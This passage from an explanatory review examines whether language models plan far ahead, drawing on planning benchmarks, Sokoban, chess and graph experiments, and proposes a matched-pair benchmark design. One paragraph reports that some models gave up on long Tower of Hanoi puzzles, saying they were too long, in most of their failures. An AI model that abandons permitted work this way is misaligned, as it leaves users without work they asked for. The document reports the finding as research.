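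GPT-5's plan seems to have been wasteful. The classical planner LAMA solved all 45 Miconic problems, and its longest plan had 1,438 actions, so GPT-5 used at least 291 more actions than LAMA on the same problem. The record length of GPT-5's plan is therefore not a sign of unusual foresight, though the comparison doesn't prove that GPT-5 served the passengers one at a time.

Writing such a plan is still difficult, because the model has to remember where the elevator is and who is still waiting, and a single illegal action makes the whole plan invalid. Earlier models could not do this even for short plans. But the task tests accurate bookkeeping, and a model can become much better at that without looking any further ahead.

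Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved every problem in Spanner, but it too has a simple rule: pick up every spanner on the way to the gate. Sokoban is a better test of foresight. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless early push can make the problem unsolvable. Each model solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The problems range from 1 box to 78, so the models may have solved mainly the small ones. The Sokoban results suggest that the models have some ability to avoid such traps, but less than one would expect from their Spanner results.

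### Failures that do not come from a short horizon

Neither success nor failure on a long plan proves whether a model can look ahead. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal, so the model has nothing to choose between.

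Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B on corridors between 5 and 100 squares long. Accuracy declined once the solution took more than about 25 moves. In the paper's summary they describe this as a limit on planning ahead, but they attribute it mainly to miscounting the squares. Even a small chance of losing count at each square would cause such a decline, because the errors accumulate.

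A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5 mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong. In an ordinary PDDL problem, every location has its own name, so the model does not have to count a row of identical symbols. That may be why models can fail on a corridor of 50 squares but write valid PDDL plans of several hundred actions.

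Models can also fail because a situation is unfamiliar. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third of these were common openings, a third came from playing 20 random moves, and the rest had pieces placed on the board at random. The table shows how often three models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

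| Model | Common openings | After 20 random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | at least 70% |

The rules of chess are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned them should not break them more often when the pieces are in unusual places. About 14% of Claude's answers were counted as illegal only because they were not in valid notation, and these made up nearly half of its illegal answers. But the researchers also asked for each move in a second notation, and illegal moves were still more common in unusual positions.

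More reasoning greatly improved play. The study measures how much a move worsens the player's position in hundredths of a pawn and counts an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate cut its average loss from about 51 to 12 in common openings and from about 850 to 299 in the random positions. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized, because the loss fell by a smaller percentage in the random positions and the improvement took far more tokens. But the absolute drop was much larger in those positions, so the results fit that view no better than the view that reasoning partly makes up for unfamiliarity.

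The researchers describe the study as observational because the groups of positions differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. It also tests single moves rather than plans. Its clearest result is about illegal moves. Knowing which actions are possible is even more basic than lookahead, because a planner that gets this wrong will write bad plans however far ahead it looks.

### Long tasks with feedback

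People often cite another measure as evidence that models can plan far ahead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task models can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by the newsletter writer foxphilip, describes the method:

1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time.
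3. They find the human time at which the model's chance of success is 50%, which is its time horizon.

According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, the tasks behind its original time horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, most of them in software.

A time horizon measures only how long the work takes a person, not how many steps ahead a model plans. A programmer who spends 27 hours on a project does not decide on every line of code at the start, and an agent does not have to either. It can write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Each correction may require looking only a step or two ahead.

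The models in the study by Corrêa and colleagues had no such help. They had to submit the whole plan at once, and one wrong action made it fail. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a program tell it what was wrong with each plan. GPT-4 solved 41 of them within 15 rounds, and these took fewer than four on average. Feedback therefore made up for much of what the model could not do in one attempt. With the same kind of feedback, it solved only 5 of 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems, so a model must also understand a problem well enough to use the corrections.

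Feedback is most useful when an agent can undo its mistakes, as when a programmer restores an earlier version of a file. It is less useful in Sokoban, where the player cannot pull a box out of a corner, or after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database. Long software tasks would therefore be better evidence of lookahead if they included early, irreversible decisions whose consequences appeared only many steps later.

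## Is short-horizon planning a shortcut?

Short-horizon planning describes how a model chooses its actions. To call it a shortcut is to make a further claim about how the model came to choose that way, and that claim needs its own evidence. The definition by Geirhos and colleagues supplies two criteria, and their account of why networks learn shortcuts supplies two more:

- The rule succeeds on the kind of data that shaped it.
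- It fails after a relevant change, meaning one that the intended solution would survive.
- The model could have learned a more general rule.
- Training produced the simpler rule because it was easier to learn.

If a model could not have learned a better rule, its failure is a limit on its ability, not a shortcut. It is hard to define which rules are "easier" to learn. Geirhos and colleagues compare a network's preference for easier rules to the way speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane", and note that what is easier depends on the network's architecture, training data, objective and learning algorithm. In their example of stars and moons, a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut of classifying the shapes by location, because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture.

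### The path-star cheat

The copying rule for path-star graphs nearly meets all four criteria. On a graph with two arms of three nodes, it gets 83% of the nodes right during training, when the model is always given the correct earlier nodes, but only half of the paths right when the model has to continue from its own output. The relevant change is therefore in the source of the earlier nodes, not in the graphs.

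*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* treats the cheat as shortcut learning and reports a training method that avoids it. Transformers trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token succeeded on every graph configuration in the test, so a more general rule than the cheat was available.

The evidence that training favored the copying rule because it was easier is good but incomplete. GPT-2 Large learned most of the smaller graphs once training hid the earlier nodes, which supports this explanation. But the model still failed when it had only the first node to predict, which the explanation doesn't account for.

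### Greedy choice and unused lookahead

The greedy agent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues meets fewer of the criteria. It did fairly well on short questions, but as questions required more hops, its accuracy fell rapidly, and the lookahead agent's fell more slowly. A better rule was also available, because the same model did better when the software passed later values back to the first choice. But the experimenters built the greedy rule into the agent, so it did not come from the model's training.

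The models in the four-in-a-row study by Chen and colleagues chose their own moves, and those moves fitted a rule that does not use the deeper lines the models had written. Almost everything else about this case is untested. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows exactly what training data shaped the rule, so it is hard to say how well the rule performs on that data. A relevant test would use positions where a move looks good at first but loses two or three plies later, but the study does not report results for such positions separately.

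The models could plausibly have learned a more general rule. As Nainani and colleagues recount, researchers have found information about the best moves up to three plies ahead inside Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network. Others have found a plan for moving the boxes inside a network that plays Sokoban. But each network trained on the game it plays, so these findings are weak evidence about what a language model could have learned from its own training.

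Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models neglect deep lines. The attention mechanism may fail to gather and compare values scattered over a long text. The models may have learned to look for conspicuous threats instead. Or they may give deep lines little weight because those lines are often wrong. Only looking for conspicuous threats would clearly be a shortcut.

### Familiar names

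Reliance on familiar names is a stronger case of shortcut learning. Models do well on problems with ordinary names, but most do worse when the names are changed, even though the structure of the problem stays the same. The newest models' performance drops much less than that of older ones, so a language model can learn to work from the stated rules.

It is less certain that the older models relied on names because that was easier to learn, but evidence from other tasks suggests it. In their survey, Song and colleagues describe a test with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for all the others. The procedure is the same for every shift, so GPT-4 seems to have learned the common cases without the general method. Song and colleagues attribute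 such preferences partly to how often words and tasks occur in the training data.

Renaming does not change how far ahead a planner has to look, so even if this is a shortcut, it does not involve the planning horizon.

| Case | Succeeds on familiar data | Fails after a relevant change | Better rule available | Learned because it was easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-star cheat | Met, by the measure used in training | Met | Met | Partly met |
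| Greedy choice by software | Partly met, on short tasks | Met | Met for the agent as a whole | Unmet |
| Neglect of deep lines in four-in-a-row | Untested | Untested | Plausible but untested | Untested |
| Reliance on familiar names | Met | Met for most models | Met for the newest models | Plausible but untested |

### Shortcuts that give the right answer

A shortcut can also be a quicker way to compute exactly the same result. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use the word in this sense. An automaton is a simple machine whose next state *q* depends only on its current state and the next input σ:

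*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ).

One example is a robot on a row of squares, where the state is the square it occupies and the inputs are "left" and "right". Working out where a given plan leads is therefore a problem of this kind, although choosing the plan is not.

The obvious method applies δ once for each input, so 100 inputs take 100 steps. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of inputs, and they prove that one always exists. A network can combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 inputs. For the robot, two layers are enough however long the row and the plan are, provided the layers are wide enough. This kind of shortcut has a long horizon, because the network computes the combined effect of all 100 steps at once.

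To see whether ordinary training finds such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind.

The networks learned solutions that were less robust than the exact ones. For example, if every 1 in a sequence of 0s and 1s flips a light switch, one method is to follow the switch through the sequence, and another is to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Both methods are exact, but if half of the training inputs are 1s, a sequence of 100 almost always contains between 35 and 65 of them. A network that has learned only which of those totals are odd may fail on a sequence with 90.

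The transformers got worse as the share of 1s moved away from one half and as sequences got longer. Recurrent networks, which update a state one input at a time, remained perfect, as did transformers that learned to write out each state and rely mainly on recent tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that a partly learned shortcut in their sense can also be a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

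Whether a repeated rule that solves every problem in a domain counts as a shortcut depends on the task. In Blocksworld, one such rule is to take down all the blocks and build the goal tower from the bottom. This rule produces a valid plan regardless of the number, arrangement or names of the blocks, so it is a sound method rather than a shortcut when the task is to write any valid plan. However, it often fails to find the shortest plan when the task requires one.

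The method of putting blocks on the table also fails if the rules of the domain change. Suppose the table has room for only five blocks and the problem has ten. A model that changes its method to fit the limit is not taking a shortcut, but one that keeps putting blocks on the table until it gets stuck probably is. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut can explain the result. The same caution applies when a sound local rule can explain the result.

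### Three rival explanations

A short horizon may instead reflect how much a model can compute in one forward pass. This could explain short latent planning, but it is less convincing for models that write out their reasoning. Those models would have to be limited in how well they collect the results from the text, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

Alternatively, the model may have the information it needs, but the procedure that selects its output does not use it. Wang and colleagues' greedy agent fits this description.

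A short horizon may also be a sensible response to unreliable simulation. If a model predicts each step correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a four-step simulation right only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. Suppose the model uses such simulations to choose between two moves, and does no better than chance when a simulation contains an error. It then picks the better move in 41% of cases plus half of the remaining 59%, or about 70%.

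| Accuracy per step | Four-step line entirely right | Better move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 70% |
| 84% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 66% | 83% |
| 95% | 81% | 91% |

If a quick look at the board after each candidate move identifies the better move 75% of the time, the model should rely on that quick look when its accuracy per step in calculating the longer line is below about 84%, and on the longer line otherwise.

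Some models do make errors at about this rate. Qwen3.5 27B correctly answered 76% of the ACPBench Hard questions about what an action changes. At that rate, it would predict four steps in a row correctly about a third of the time. The strongest models are far more reliable in formal puzzles. GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 actions, and a model must get each action right about 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of writing just 1,000 without an error. Unreliable simulation is therefore a poor explanation for a short horizon in such puzzles, but it is more plausible in games, where a model must also predict what its opponent will do.

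This explanation also doesn't fit well with how little the deep lines seem to count. A planner with graded scores should usually give an unreliable line a small weight rather than ignore it, but in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, the weight on deep lines was close to zero for every model.

### Planning with an imperfect model

Both mathematical and experimental results support the idea that a planner can do better by looking less far ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planners that estimate the rules of a problem from a limited number of observations. Each planner has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every step of delay. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

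Let γ₀ be the discount factor used to judge the plan, and γ the one the planner uses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(γ₀ − γ)*R*max / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + [2*R*max / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2|*S*||*A*||Π| / δ) / (2*n*)].

Here *R*max is the largest possible reward, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and *n* is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. Π is the set of policies that are optimal at that γ under at least one set of transition rules.

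The first part of the formula is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the horizon grows. The second is the loss from relying on a faulty estimate, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data. Jiang and colleagues explain the second loss as overfitting. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). With a longer horizon, many more policies can be optimal, and some of them look good only because of errors in the estimate. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ is high enough.

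The formula is too loose to give the best horizon. For a problem of that size with 50 observations of each action in each state, it allows a loss at γ = 0.9 that is larger than any that could occur. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions and judged every plan at γ₀ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose as the planners got more data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99.

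A second experiment is closer to the situation of a language model that knows the rules but can explore only some of the possibilities. In it, a tree-search program had an accurate simulator for a task that usually lasted hundreds of steps. The program earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased when the program could run more simulations.

If the horizon is short because predictions are unreliable, it should vary with how reliable they are. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2019) describes a system that estimates how much prediction error builds up around each state and sets the horizon accordingly, which makes learning more efficient. A language model that did the same would plan further ahead when its opponent's replies are forced. Qwen 3.7 Max did this in the Chinese chess example, but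 a single game is weak evidence.

Looking less far ahead can be harmless even when the simulation is perfect. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) shows that certain properties of a problem's rewards and transitions limit how much a planner can lose by looking less far ahead. The elevator problems are an informal example, since a planner that handles one passenger at a time always finds a valid plan.

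These results show that a short horizon can be the right choice, but not that language models have one for this reason. A sensible short horizon could also become a shortcut. If a model learned in training to ignore deep lines because they were usually wrong, and kept ignoring them after they became reliable, it would fail under a relevant change.

### How people simulate new games

People also look only a short way ahead in unfamiliar games, and do fairly well. Collins and colleagues model this with a simulated player called the Intuitive Gamer. For each legal move, it scores the resulting board by how much the move advances its own goal and blocks its opponent's. It is more likely to choose higher-scoring moves, but does not always choose the best one. To judge whether a game is fair, it plays the game against itself about six times and uses the results.

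The researchers also had 302 people play new games against one another, making 9,892 moves in total. In roughly 90% of the games, the Intuitive Gamer fit the moves better than random choice or a model that looks about five steps ahead. It fit less well for tic-tac-toe, which people already know, and for some games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, when there are fewer moves to consider, models that look further ahead fit about as well.

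Collins and colleagues call this approach resource-rational, meaning that it gives good results for the effort it takes. The Intuitive Gamer evaluates about 500 times fewer boards than the deeper player. Its estimates of who will win are less accurate, but still much closer to perfect play than a random player's.

This is a good reason not to treat a short horizon as a shortcut by default. The Intuitive Gamer uses the same general rule in more than 100 games, whereas a shortcut typically depends on some peculiarity of the training data. However, the comparison only partly fits the models in the four-in-a-row study. A person saves effort by looking only one move ahead. As Chen and colleagues point out, language models write the deeper lines and then do not seem to use them, so saving effort cannot explain their short horizon.

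### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about the effects of removing the local cue (such as a node to copy, a plausible-looking score or a familiar name), making the simulation more accurate, and allowing more computation.

| Explanation | Local cue removed | More accurate simulation | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shortcut | Worse results if removed only at test time; better planning if removed during training | Little change | Little change without new training |
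| Limit of one forward pass | The same limit remains | Little change, unless the results appear in the text | Longer horizon, especially with written steps |
| Output selection | Nearly random choices, unless later values replace the cue | Little change, unless later values reach the first choice | Better results only if it goes into comparing futures |
| Unreliable simulation | More reliance on lookahead | Longer horizon | Longer horizon if the extra work reduces errors |

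Researchers have tested the removal of cues most thoroughly. Xu and colleagues used a task with no node to copy and no local difference between the arms, and most of the models trained on it learned to look three to five steps ahead. This supports the shortcut explanation, because Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure with the cue in place, though on slightly longer arms. But the models could still look only a limited number of steps ahead, as the forward-pass explanation predicts.

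Graph size does not explain that limit, because models not trained on the task failed on a graph of only 13 nodes with two long arms but easily solved larger graphs with shorter arms. When the small transformer failed at four steps, it spread its attention almost evenly over the arms, so it showed no sign of a partial search. The limit seems to come at least partly from learning the method, because models that had learned it at five steps could carry it out on arms of up to eight.

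There is less evidence on more accurate simulation. Wang and colleagues gave their agents the true transitions. The greedy agent still fell into traps, while passing later values back helped, which supports the output-selection explanation for that agent. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing models that choose for themselves. In one experiment, a program gave models only the valid moves in a board puzzle, along with their previous move. None of the models solved any puzzles. GPT-5 with reasoning returned to an earlier position in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92%.

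Knowing which moves are legal was therefore not enough. But the program did not show where a sequence of several moves would lead, so the models could still have failed partly because they simulated moves unreliably.

More computation has had mixed effects. Writing out the steps let Xu and colleagues' models solve 20-step graphs, which fits the forward-pass explanation, although the models had been taught which steps to write. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger token budget barely helped the greedy agent. Beam search and short lookahead soon stopped improving, while FLARE kept improving. The output-selection explanation predicts this pattern.

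More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B win at four-in-a-row, but in the only analysis that gave its deep lines noticeable weight, they had less weight at the high reasoning setting than at the medium one. The unreliable-simulation explanation predicts more weight at the high setting if the extra reasoning made the model's simulations more reliable, but the study does not measure whether it did.

None of these studies gave a model verified lines several moves deep and then measured whether it relied on them more. If the model relied on them more, that would support the explanation that its simulation is unreliable. If it still ignored them, a learned shortcut or a failure to pass values back would be more likely.

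## How can a benchmark tell planning from pattern reuse?

Most planning benchmarks report how often a model succeeds, but a short planning horizon is only one possible cause of a low score. A model may also misread the problem, make a mistake while carrying out a sound plan, or give a valid answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. It may succeed with little lookahead because it has memorized the problem, recognizes the names, or uses a simple rule that happens to work.

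### What a success rate mixes together

PlanBench's problems have been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested recent models on some of these problems without any planning software. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%, whereas GPT-4 solved about 4% in 2023. Gemini may plan much better than GPT-5.4, or it may have trained on the problems, and the score alone doesn't show which.

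A model that knows exactly what to do can still fail on a long plan, because errors accumulate. If they are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, a model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

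*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Here *p* is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A model with 99.9% accuracy therefore completes plans ten times as long, but it may not look any further ahead.

Sinha and colleagues measured execution alone by giving models the plan. A dictionary in the prompt gave a number for each word. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to decide. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half of the runs.

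Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in one turn. *LEAD* (2026) also argues that failures on long puzzles often come from execution. A decline in accuracy on longer plans is therefore weak evidence of a short horizon unless the benchmark measures execution separately.

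Some models give up on a puzzle before seriously attempting it. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The largest puzzles had 12 disks and took 4,095 moves, which the researchers judged to be within the models' output limits. The model abandoned the puzzle and said it was too long in 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

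A model that gives up might have failed anyway, so these figures do not measure how many puzzles it could have solved. But fine-tuning on solutions without such statements reduced how often the model gave up by more than half. It also improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on all correct solutions did, which suggests that some of the failures were avoidable.

The answer key can be wrong too. La Malfa and colleagues checked Natural Plan, a Google benchmark about planning meetings and trips, and found calendar problems with several valid answers but only one in the key. In the key for the trip problems, a travel day counts as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted it only in the city of departure. GPT-5.4 scored 5% on the trip problems and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. Much of that difference may come from how the models count days.

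Using a language model as the judge also adds noise. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The highest and lowest scores differed by 12 percentage points on one task and by an average of 6.8 points across seven tasks.

When a problem comes as a picture, the model also has to read it correctly. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents GridProbe, a benchmark that uses the same Sokoban boards to test whether a model can name objects, give their coordinates, predict the result of one move, track the player over 5 to 20 moves, and solve the level. One small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave the right coordinates 83% of the time when the board was text and 23% when it was an image.

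Training only the vision part of this model to read boards raised its success rate on Sokoban levels, with a few moves per turn, from 5.8% to 20.4%. Training on a solver's solutions brought no improvement. Many failures that looked like bad planning therefore came from misreading the board.

GridProbe attributes the remaining failures of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to multi-step planning by elimination, as it does for any model that can read the board and apply the rules. But GPT-6.1 gave the player's correct final position in about 87% of the tracking problems, so it may have failed some levels because it lost track of the player rather than because it looked too few moves ahead.

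An agent's score can also understate how well the model can plan. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote the whole plan in advance. When an agent acted one step at a time, success never exceeded 40%. Acting step by step cannot be harder in principle, because the agent could write the whole plan first and then follow it. The agents did worse because they mostly acted without checking the current state, and one illegal action ended the attempt.

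### Seven design rules

A benchmark can prevent many of these confusions by following seven rules.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Generate new problems for each test | A model recalls a published answer |
| Rename the objects and actions | A model relies on familiar words |
| Run every plan through a validator | A key rejects valid plans, or a judge accepts invalid ones |
| Set difficulty by the lookahead required, not by plan length | Slips in a long plan look like a short horizon |
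| Balance local cues across the correct answers | A model guesses from word order, position or frequency |
| Include traps, where the best-looking first step is wrong | A greedy policy passes the test |
| Compare the model with simple baselines | A score looks impressive although a simple program matches it |

New problems alone are not enough to distinguish planning from pattern reuse, because a generator can produce thousands of problems that one rule solves. Renaming the terms in a problem has a similar limit. Problems renamed with random strings can be easier than those renamed with misleading words, so a benchmark should use several sets of names.

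A validator accepts any plan that works. In SokoBench, Monti and colleagues instead required an exact match with the shortest solution. This is harmless when the puzzle is a corridor, but in ordinary Sokoban it would reject many good plans.

With a formal model of the task, a benchmark can also include problems that provably have no solution. In *Testing the Planning Claims*, models and agents recognized such problems in fewer than 10% of attempts. A system that writes plausible plans by reusing patterns would fail this test, but a system that plans fairly well could also fail, because proving that no plan exists means ruling out every possible one.

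Lookahead is harder to measure than the number of actions in a plan. Debnath and colleagues found that the classical planning heuristic *h*add ranks problems in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plan (an average correlation of 0.93). The heuristic estimates the work needed to reach the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false. The three-block problem is difficult only because putting B on C buries A, and this difficulty disappears under that assumption. The heuristic is therefore useful for choosing problems of similar length, but the benchmark must set the required lookahead another way.

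*AquaMend* (2026) shows why the required planning depth matters. It presents a method that helps embodied agents, such as robots, find which of their beliefs about the world is wrong. On the paper's standard tasks, the method did about as well as a planner that looked two observations ahead, so those tasks could not show whether deeper planning would help. A second set of tasks controlled the required depth. The table gives the expected risk on these tasks, where lower is better.

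| Possible beliefs | Two steps ahead | Three steps ahead | Complete planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.679 | 3.484 | 3.484 |
| 6 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 3.750 |

Looking two steps ahead was enough in problems with only three possible beliefs, so a short-sighted planner would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up of such problems.

GridProbe balances the answers to its questions about single moves. Each of the five possible outcomes is correct equally often, and three of them are kinds of blocked move, so a model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%. The same principle applies to the first action in a planning test. If the correct action usually comes first in the list, or leads to the object that the text mentions most often, a model can find it without planning.

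The best-looking first step should be right in half of a benchmark's problems and wrong in the other half. If it is always wrong, a model can pass by always avoiding it.

The baselines should include a greedy policy, a one-step lookahead and a retrieval program that finds the most similar solved problem and copies its answer. Random play is also worth including because the same score can be above chance in one game and below it in another. In GridProbe, random moves solved only 0.5% of the Sokoban levels but about 7% of the mazes.

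### A matched-pair test

To test for lookahead, a benchmark can use pairs of problems that are identical for the first *h* steps but have different correct first actions. The equal-arm graphs in earlier experiments use a similar idea. The following example adds an irreversible decision.

A robot in a start room must take one of two tokens, A or B, and the door then locks behind it. The robot has to pass three machines, each of which exchanges the robot's token for another. The exit at the end opens only for token F.

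| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Take A or B | Take A or B |
| Machine 1 | A becomes K, B becomes M | A becomes K, B becomes M |
| Machine 2 | K becomes T, M becomes R | K becomes T, M becomes R |
| Machine 3 | T becomes F, R becomes W | T becomes W, R becomes F |
| Exit | Opens for F | Opens for F |
| Correct first action | Take A | Take B |

Taking a token and using a machine each count as one action. Everything that can happen in the first three actions is the same in both problems, so *h* = 3. The problems differ only in the result of the fourth action. Both descriptions contain the same words equally often, so the problems can't be told apart by counting words.

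The experimenters would replace the letters with new random strings for each pair and shuffle the order of the statements and of the two options. The model reads the entire description, including the part about machine 3, so the benchmark tests whether it uses that part when it chooses a token.

Only the first action counts towards the score, so later slips do not matter. Suppose a rule uses nothing beyond the first *h* steps and takes A with probability *q*. Since both problems look the same to this rule, *q* is the same in both, and its expected accuracy is

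½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

A fixed rule takes the same token in both problems of a pair, so it gets exactly one right. A rule that chooses at random is equally likely to get both right or both wrong, each with probability *q*(1 − *q*). Accuracy reliably above 50% therefore shows that something beyond the first *h* steps affected the choice.

The two results from one pair are not independent, so the simplest analysis uses one randomly chosen problem from each pair. To tell a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials must be about

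*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

About 200 different pairs are therefore enough, and the model would need to answer at least 115 correctly. Asking about the same pair 200 times would not work, because the model could repeat the same lucky guess each time.

The experimenters can increase *h* by adding machines before the one that differs. They can keep the plan length constant by adding a plain corridor after the exit and making it shorter when there are more machines. With three machines, the robot takes 5 actions to open the exit and 15 to move through the corridor, for a plan of 20 actions. With ten machines, it takes 12 and 8, which is also 20. If accuracy falls as *h* rises, plan length cannot be the reason.

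But a longer chain of machines is also harder to trace, so the test should include a control question, such as which token the robot would hold after the last machine if it took A. A model that answers this correctly for both tokens but still takes the wrong one can work out the result of each choice but does not use it when choosing. A model that answers incorrectly has a more basic problem, which is trouble tracing the chain.

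Adding a small early reward to both problems can mislead a greedy policy. Suppose machine 1 gives one point for token A and the exit gives ten. A greedy policy chooses A in both problems, but A is correct only in problem 1. A model might choose the correct token 90% of the time in problem 1 and 40% of the time in problem 2. Its average of 65% would show that its choices depend on more than the first three steps, and the gap between the two problems would show that the early point still biases it toward A.

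The simple baselines all fail here. A greedy policy and a one-step lookahead each score 50%. A retrieval program scores lower if its library contains the other half of each pair, because the most similar problem then has the opposite answer.

### What the matched pairs can and cannot show

The result is valid only if the model has never seen the pairs. Otherwise, it could recall the right token for each description without tracing anything. The experimenters should generate the pairs after the model's training has ended and keep them private. Training on other puzzles of the same kind, by contrast, might teach a model to trace tokens through machines. This is real lookahead, but it may be limited to this type of puzzle, so a good test would use several types.

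A model could also reach 60% accuracy by solving one problem in five through looking ahead and guessing on the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The accuracy also doesn't show how the model found an answer. It might follow A forward, work backward from F, or trace only one token and take the other when that one fails, without comparing two futures.

A good result shows that a model can look ahead when a puzzle makes the decision obvious, but it may still choose greedily on a website where nothing marks the important choice. A score near 50% is also ambiguous, because the model may have misread the problem or lost track of the tokens. The control questions help reduce this ambiguity.

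Experimenters should run the test both with and without written reasoning. Strong reasoning models can probably trace a short chain easily in writing, so their results on long chains and the trap version will be more interesting.

### Looking inside the process

Outcomes show that distant information affected the choice, but not where the model used it. To find that out, researchers have to change the process and see whether the choice changes.

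Researchers could extend Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment by changing a written line instead of removing it. If a model has written that R becomes W, they can change W to F, change what it wrote about T to match, delete the conclusions that follow, and let the model choose again. If the model switches from A to B, that would be good evidence that its choice depended on the written line.

If the choice stays the same, the model may have ignored the line, but it may also have reread the problem and corrected the error, or already settled on a token in its activations. Edited text can also disturb a model in general. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in the record led to more mistakes, so the researchers should make a similar edit to an irrelevant line and compare the effects. Outsiders often cannot run this test on commercial models because the companies show only summaries of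 the reasoning.

The other method is activation patching, which suits matched pairs because the two descriptions have the same structure. Patching the statement about machine 3 would be the same as giving the model the other problem. A more informative test would find where the model represents an intermediate result, such as holding T after machine 2, and replace T with R. If the model plans with this representation, its first choice should change.

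This method requires access to the model's internals, which usually means an open model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn that a probe can find patterns that come from the probe itself rather than the model, and that tracing a full mechanism takes a lot of manual work. A large benchmark therefore cannot examine the process for every problem, but it could test outcomes on all its problems and examine the process on a small sample.

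### How recent benchmarks compare

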